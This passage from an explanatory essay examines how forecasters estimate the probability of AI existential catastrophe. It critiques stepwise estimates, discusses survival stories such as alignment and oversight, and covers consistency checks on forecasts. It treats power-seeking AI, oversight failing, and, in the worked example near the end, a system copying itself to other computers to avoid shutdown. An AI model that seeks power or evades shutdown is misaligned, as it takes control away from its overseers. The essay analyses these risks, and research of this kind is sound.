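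Correcting for the three errors would not make the prediction plausible. The estimate omits no routes, because the prediction includes all three events. Compression would make the estimate too high, since people who avoid extreme numbers would overstate the chance of each event. The events are slightly dependent, because a person in the sea is more exposed to lightning, but the combined probability would be negligible even if the lightning were 100 times more likely.

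Carlsmith noticed that if you did win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction has foresight, which would make the other predicted events more likely. Suppose the chance of foresight is one in a billion, the chance of winning by luck is one in 10 million, and the chance of both the lightning and the shark by luck is one in a million billion. After a win, the probability of foresight rises to about 1%, so the chance of the lightning and the shark is also about 1%.

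Multiplying the probabilities of the three coincidences without allowing for this gives an answer that is too low by a factor of about ten trillion. But the corrected total is still only about one in a billion, which is too small to be a reason to stay out of the sea. So even an enormous conditioning error can make no practical difference. For AI, moving from 5% to 20% would be a much smaller correction but could change what a government should do.

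The source of a prediction also affects how its steps are connected. Carlsmith mentions a chief executive who announces a very detailed plan for a company's success. The steps are more likely to happen together because the executive can push for all of them. An outsider who makes an equally detailed forecast about a technology has no such influence, so multiplying the steps' probabilities is more appropriate.

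### Using the label fairly

A critic who says an estimate involves the multiple-stage fallacy should name the faulty step, identify the error, and give a better number with a reason for it. If the estimate omits a route to the outcome, the critic should describe that route and say how likely it is.

One reader of Kaufman's spreadsheet came close to this without using the label. Kaufman had given a 30% chance that nobody would be interested in simulating him, even if someone had cared enough to extract the information from his brain. The reader thought that such interest should make the number lower, an objection about conditioning. Kaufman replied that a future society might take only the information it needed, or run him just long enough to answer a few questions, so anyone can weigh his reason against the reader's. The reader didn't suggest another number, but lowering the 30% to 5% would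 have raised Kaufman's total by about a third.

A critic can also fairly start with a suspicion, as long as they present it as one. Bensinger offered the fallacy only as a first guess about Carlsmith's mistake. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he worried that it might be rude to reject a careful analysis without examining its premises or offering an equally detailed one. Soares later examined the report's premises.

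Sometimes a critic objects only that a step relies on a factual mistake, as when Yudkowsky said that the neuroscientist had misunderstood death. The critic should then dispute the factual claim without invoking the multiple-stage fallacy.

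## Checking an estimate by breaking down the opposite outcome

Forecasters can check their own stepwise estimate of catastrophe by making a second one for survival. The two probabilities have to add up to 100%. If the steps to catastrophe multiply to 10% and the steps to survival multiply to 30%, the forecaster has made a mistake or left something out.

The survival estimate has to use new judgments. Carlsmith's reversed premises did not, so they only turned his 5% for catastrophe into 95% for survival. Soares wanted forecasters to make a separate list of things that must all go right for survival and reconcile it with their list of steps to catastrophe.

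### Three conditions for survival

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives an example list of what humanity needs to be alive in 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. Moderate doubt about each step can make survival look unlikely just as easily as it can make catastrophe look unlikely.

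If humanity needs all three, its chance of survival is at most 22.5%, so the chance of catastrophe is at least 77.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is also a lower bound, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But he thought the routes he left out added only a percentage point or two, and anyone who agrees with him about that can't also accept 77.5%.

Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions to survive. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and researchers who weren't very competent might still solve a fairly easy problem. He also found it unclear what a probability of "needing" all three would mean. A forecaster can avoid that difficulty by estimating the chance of survival when at least one condition fails.

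Suppose survival is certain when all three conditions hold. A 95% chance of survival overall then requires about a 94% chance of survival when at least one condition fails. If that chance is 50% instead, the overall chance of survival is 22.5% + 77.5% × 50%, or about 61%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 39%.

By Carlsmith's estimates, the conditions can't all be necessary. He gave a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the dangerous kind of AI affordably by 2070, and in that case humanity can reach 2070 without solving alignment. That 35% alone exceeds the 22.5% limit. If the 22.5% applies only to the other 65%, the chance of survival comes to about 50%. The remaining disagreement with Carlsmith is still large, but it is entirely about what happens once such AI is possible.

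Carlsmith also suggested a breakdown that avoids most of his premises. The reader estimates the chance that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and then the chance that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what follows. Suppose they think catastrophe is 90% likely if it arrives. A reader who gives the arrival a 65% chance and their view a 10% chance of being right gets 0.65 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.9%, before counting any other way catastrophe could happen. To keep the total at 5.1%, the reader has to give their view less than a 9% chance. Some readers will find that reasonable, but they might not have noticed that the 5.1% estimate commits them to it.

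### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start by asking how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. They describe four possibilities, any one of which would be enough:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
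- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

Failing to survive includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include AI systems merely holding political power.

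Cappelen and colleagues compare the calculation to tossing up to four biased coins, stopping at the first heads. Heads means that a safeguard works and humanity survives. Each percentage below is the chance that a safeguard works if the ones to its left have failed. P(doom) is the product of the four chances of failure.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | p(doom) |
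|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist's and pessimist's estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. The paper mistakenly gives this as the ratio between their chances of survival, which is only about three. It also gives a p(doom) of 24% to 81% for a hesitant pessimist who thinks each safeguard has a 5% to 25% chance of working, but the correct range is 32% to 81%.

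Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers because they see serious obstacles to every survival story. Heavy investment and recent progress make a technical plateau doubtful, and a ban would require competing countries to stop together. AI systems may compete with humans for resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for millennia. They conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. One of their arguments is that if the chance of a technical plateau or a ban is at most 80%, alignment or oversight must have more than a 75% chance of working to keep the risk below 5%, because 20% × 25% is 5%.

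### Multiplying the failures of safeguards

The paper is about survival, but its calculation is a stepwise estimate of catastrophe, with four failures as the steps. So it isn't the separate breakdown of survival that Soares asked for, and it is open to the same three errors as Carlsmith's estimate.

The moderate optimist's 6.25% is the 1 in 2^n that Soares warned about. Someone could split the cultural plateau into a treaty and a moral taboo, either of which would be enough, and give each a 50% chance. The risk would then fall to 3.1%, although nothing about AI had changed. The two-number argument is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't depend on how many safeguards a person lists.

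Cappelen and colleagues ask for conditional probabilities, so they avoid the crudest conditioning error. But they acknowledge that alignment and oversight share a difficulty, because AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control. If the moderate optimist therefore lowers the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 20%, the risk rises from 6.25% to 10%.

Safeguards can also undermine each other. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The lack of a ban could therefore mean either that governments are reckless or that oversight has worked so well that they saw no need for one.

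The case against oversight may exaggerate the risk in the same way as the year-by-year estimate in Harms's example. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks accumulate over thousands of years. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Using the average risk for every year gives humanity a 22% chance of lasting 3,000 years, but the correct figure is 52%. Cappelen and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that new capabilities keep creating new dangers, so a safe past is less reassuring than it would be if the technology stayed the same.

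### Missing survival stories

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung points out that overlooking a survival story makes the calculated risk too high. His example is a world with many powerful AI systems that don't share human goals but keep one another in check, so that none can take over. Adding a category for "all other ways to survive" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of possibilities they haven't thought of.

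Dung therefore uses the survival stories to set an upper bound on the risk, and arguments like Carlsmith's to set a lower bound. If a person's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of them is wrong. For example, Soares's 77% by 2070 is inconsistent with the pessimist's 65.6% over thousands of years, unless Soares's figure includes outcomes that the survival stories don't count as doom.

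Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their method gives an upper bound and were happy to add a fifth story, but doubted that it would change much. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend may have some other reason, but probably won't. If a fifth story has a 20% chance of working after the others fail, it cuts every estimate of catastrophe by a fifth, so the pessimist's falls from 66% to 52%. The comparison is generous to their method, though, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, but have no such experience of civilisations surviving advanced AI.

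Other critics disputed particular stories. One argued that conflict with AI needn't lead to destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and usually coexist. Cappelen and colleagues replied that countries deter each other partly because their power is comparable, and humans may be unable to deter much stronger AI systems. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that unrest over lost jobs could bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues answered that such unrest has usually only delayed automation, although some restrictions have lasted, such as New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol. Kate Vredenburgh raised the possibility that humanity survives but stays very badly off. Cappelen and colleagues' definition of doom leaves this outcome out, and including it could only raise the estimated probability of doom.

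### Coherence and accuracy

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Asking someone for the chances of catastrophe and survival together is a weak test of coherence, because they can get one answer by subtracting the other from 100%. Under the formula from support theory, the two answers also add up to 100% however biased the person is.

Using a separate list for each outcome reveals more. In the support theory example, the imaginary reader gives catastrophe 27% after reading a list of routes to it, but gives survival 86% after reading a list of ways things could go well. These add up to 113%, so the reader can see that the lists have influenced the answers.

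Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) write in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that people often give incoherent answers to related questions. Early studies found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy, but Collins and colleagues think those studies were too small and measured coherence badly. Later research found links. Superforecasters, for instance, are more coherent than other forecasters.

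*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski et al., 2013) reports two experiments that used incoherence to improve group estimates. The researchers gave 58 students 60 topics, such as who first walked on the Moon. For each topic, the students judged how likely it was that one statement was true, that it was false, that a rival statement was true, and that either statement was true. The researchers adjusted each student's answers to make them coherent and gave more weight to students whose original answers were more coherent. The resulting estimates were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average.

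The adjustment moves the answers as little as possible. If someone gives catastrophe 30% and survival 80%, the nearest pair that adds up to 100% is 25% and 75%. Whatever happens, the new pair is slightly closer to the truth overall. If humanity survives, the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.13 to 0.125. The adjustment can't settle a disagreement between catastrophe estimates of 5% and 77%, because each is coherent when paired with the matching survival estimate, 95% for the first and 23% for the second.

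*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports further evidence from nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election. Giving more weight to people who seemed more credible made the adjusted forecasts more accurate. But Collins and colleagues found that people's coherence on one task was only a limited guide to their accuracy on another, so coherent answers about the Moon landing are little reason to trust someone's p(doom).

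*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested AI forecasters in a similar way, partly because nobody can score long-range forecasts until the outcomes are known. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving the Republicans and Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning an election. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed on questions from forecasting websites and on questions written from news articles. It also shows the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error across the models tested, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none.

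| Check | Failures, websites | Failures, news | Correlation with error, websites | Correlation with error, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two steps multiply to the chance of both | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Three steps multiply to the chance of all three | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% did not reliably predict accuracy. On the news questions, models that did worse on this check tended to forecast slightly better. Checking that the probabilities of the steps multiply to the overall probability was much more informative. But Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models, all from 2024, and more capable models may be better at both forecasting and consistency.

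When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent, its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. Uninformative forecasts can also pass some consistency checks. If a model answers 50% to every question, its probabilities for each event and its opposite add up to 100%, but it fails the two-step check because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. Human forecasters can do the same thing, since some people write 50% to mean that they have no idea.

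### A worked check

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070. She can check her estimate as follows:

1. Write down a direct estimate of the whole.
2. List the steps to catastrophe, give each a conditional probability and multiply.
3. On another day, list what has to go right for humanity to survive, and multiply again.
4. Ask whether the results can both be true, given what each list leaves out.
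5. If they can't, merge or split steps until both lists give a number for the same event, then compare those numbers.

Her direct estimate is 20%. For the steps to catastrophe, she gives an 80% chance that people build AI systems able to take over, a 50% chance that some deployed system seeks power, and a 25% chance that people fail to regain control. These multiply to 10%, and she can't think of any other route to catastrophe.

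A week later she lists what survival requires if people build such systems. Developers have to find a working alignment method in time (50%), and all of them have to use it (60%). These multiply to 30%. She adds the 20% chance that nobody builds the systems and gets a survival probability of at most 20% + 80% × 30%, or 44%. The probability of catastrophe is then at least 56%, which contradicts her earlier estimate of 10%.

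She merges the two survival conditions into one, that no deployed system seeks power. She has just given this condition a 30% probability, but the steps in her catastrophe estimate implied 50%, because she had forgotten about careless developers. She accepts the 30%, which raises her catastrophe estimate to 14%.

The rest of the gap comes from the last step. In her survival list, she assumes that deploying any power-seeking system is fatal, but in her catastrophe list, she gives people a 75% chance of regaining control. She decides that deployment isn't always fatal, so not all of her survival conditions were necessary.

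But the 75% may be too high, so she splits that step in two. People have to notice the problem in time (80%) and then shut the system down (75%), which gives 60%. Splitting a step can lower a number through compression alone, but while splitting this one she also remembered that the system might have copied itself to other computers, so she keeps the 60%.

| Estimate | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
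| Direct | 20% |
| Catastrophe steps, first version | 10% |
| Survival conditions, first version | 56% or more |
| After allowing for careless developers | 14% |
| After lowering the chance of regaining control to 60% | 22% |

Adding the chance of regaining control to her survival list brings survival to 78%, so the two lists now agree. They are also close to her direct estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe, but that is weak support, because she remembered that figure and may have stopped revising when she got near it. Both lists could also share a mistake, such as too high a chance that anyone builds these systems by 2070.

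Someone else could pass every consistency check with a very different answer. If he agrees with her on every step except the last, where he gives people a 98% chance of regaining control, his estimates are about 1% for catastrophe and 99% for survival. To choose between the two sets of estimates, a reader needs evidence about whether people could notice and shut down an AI system that was trying to stop them.
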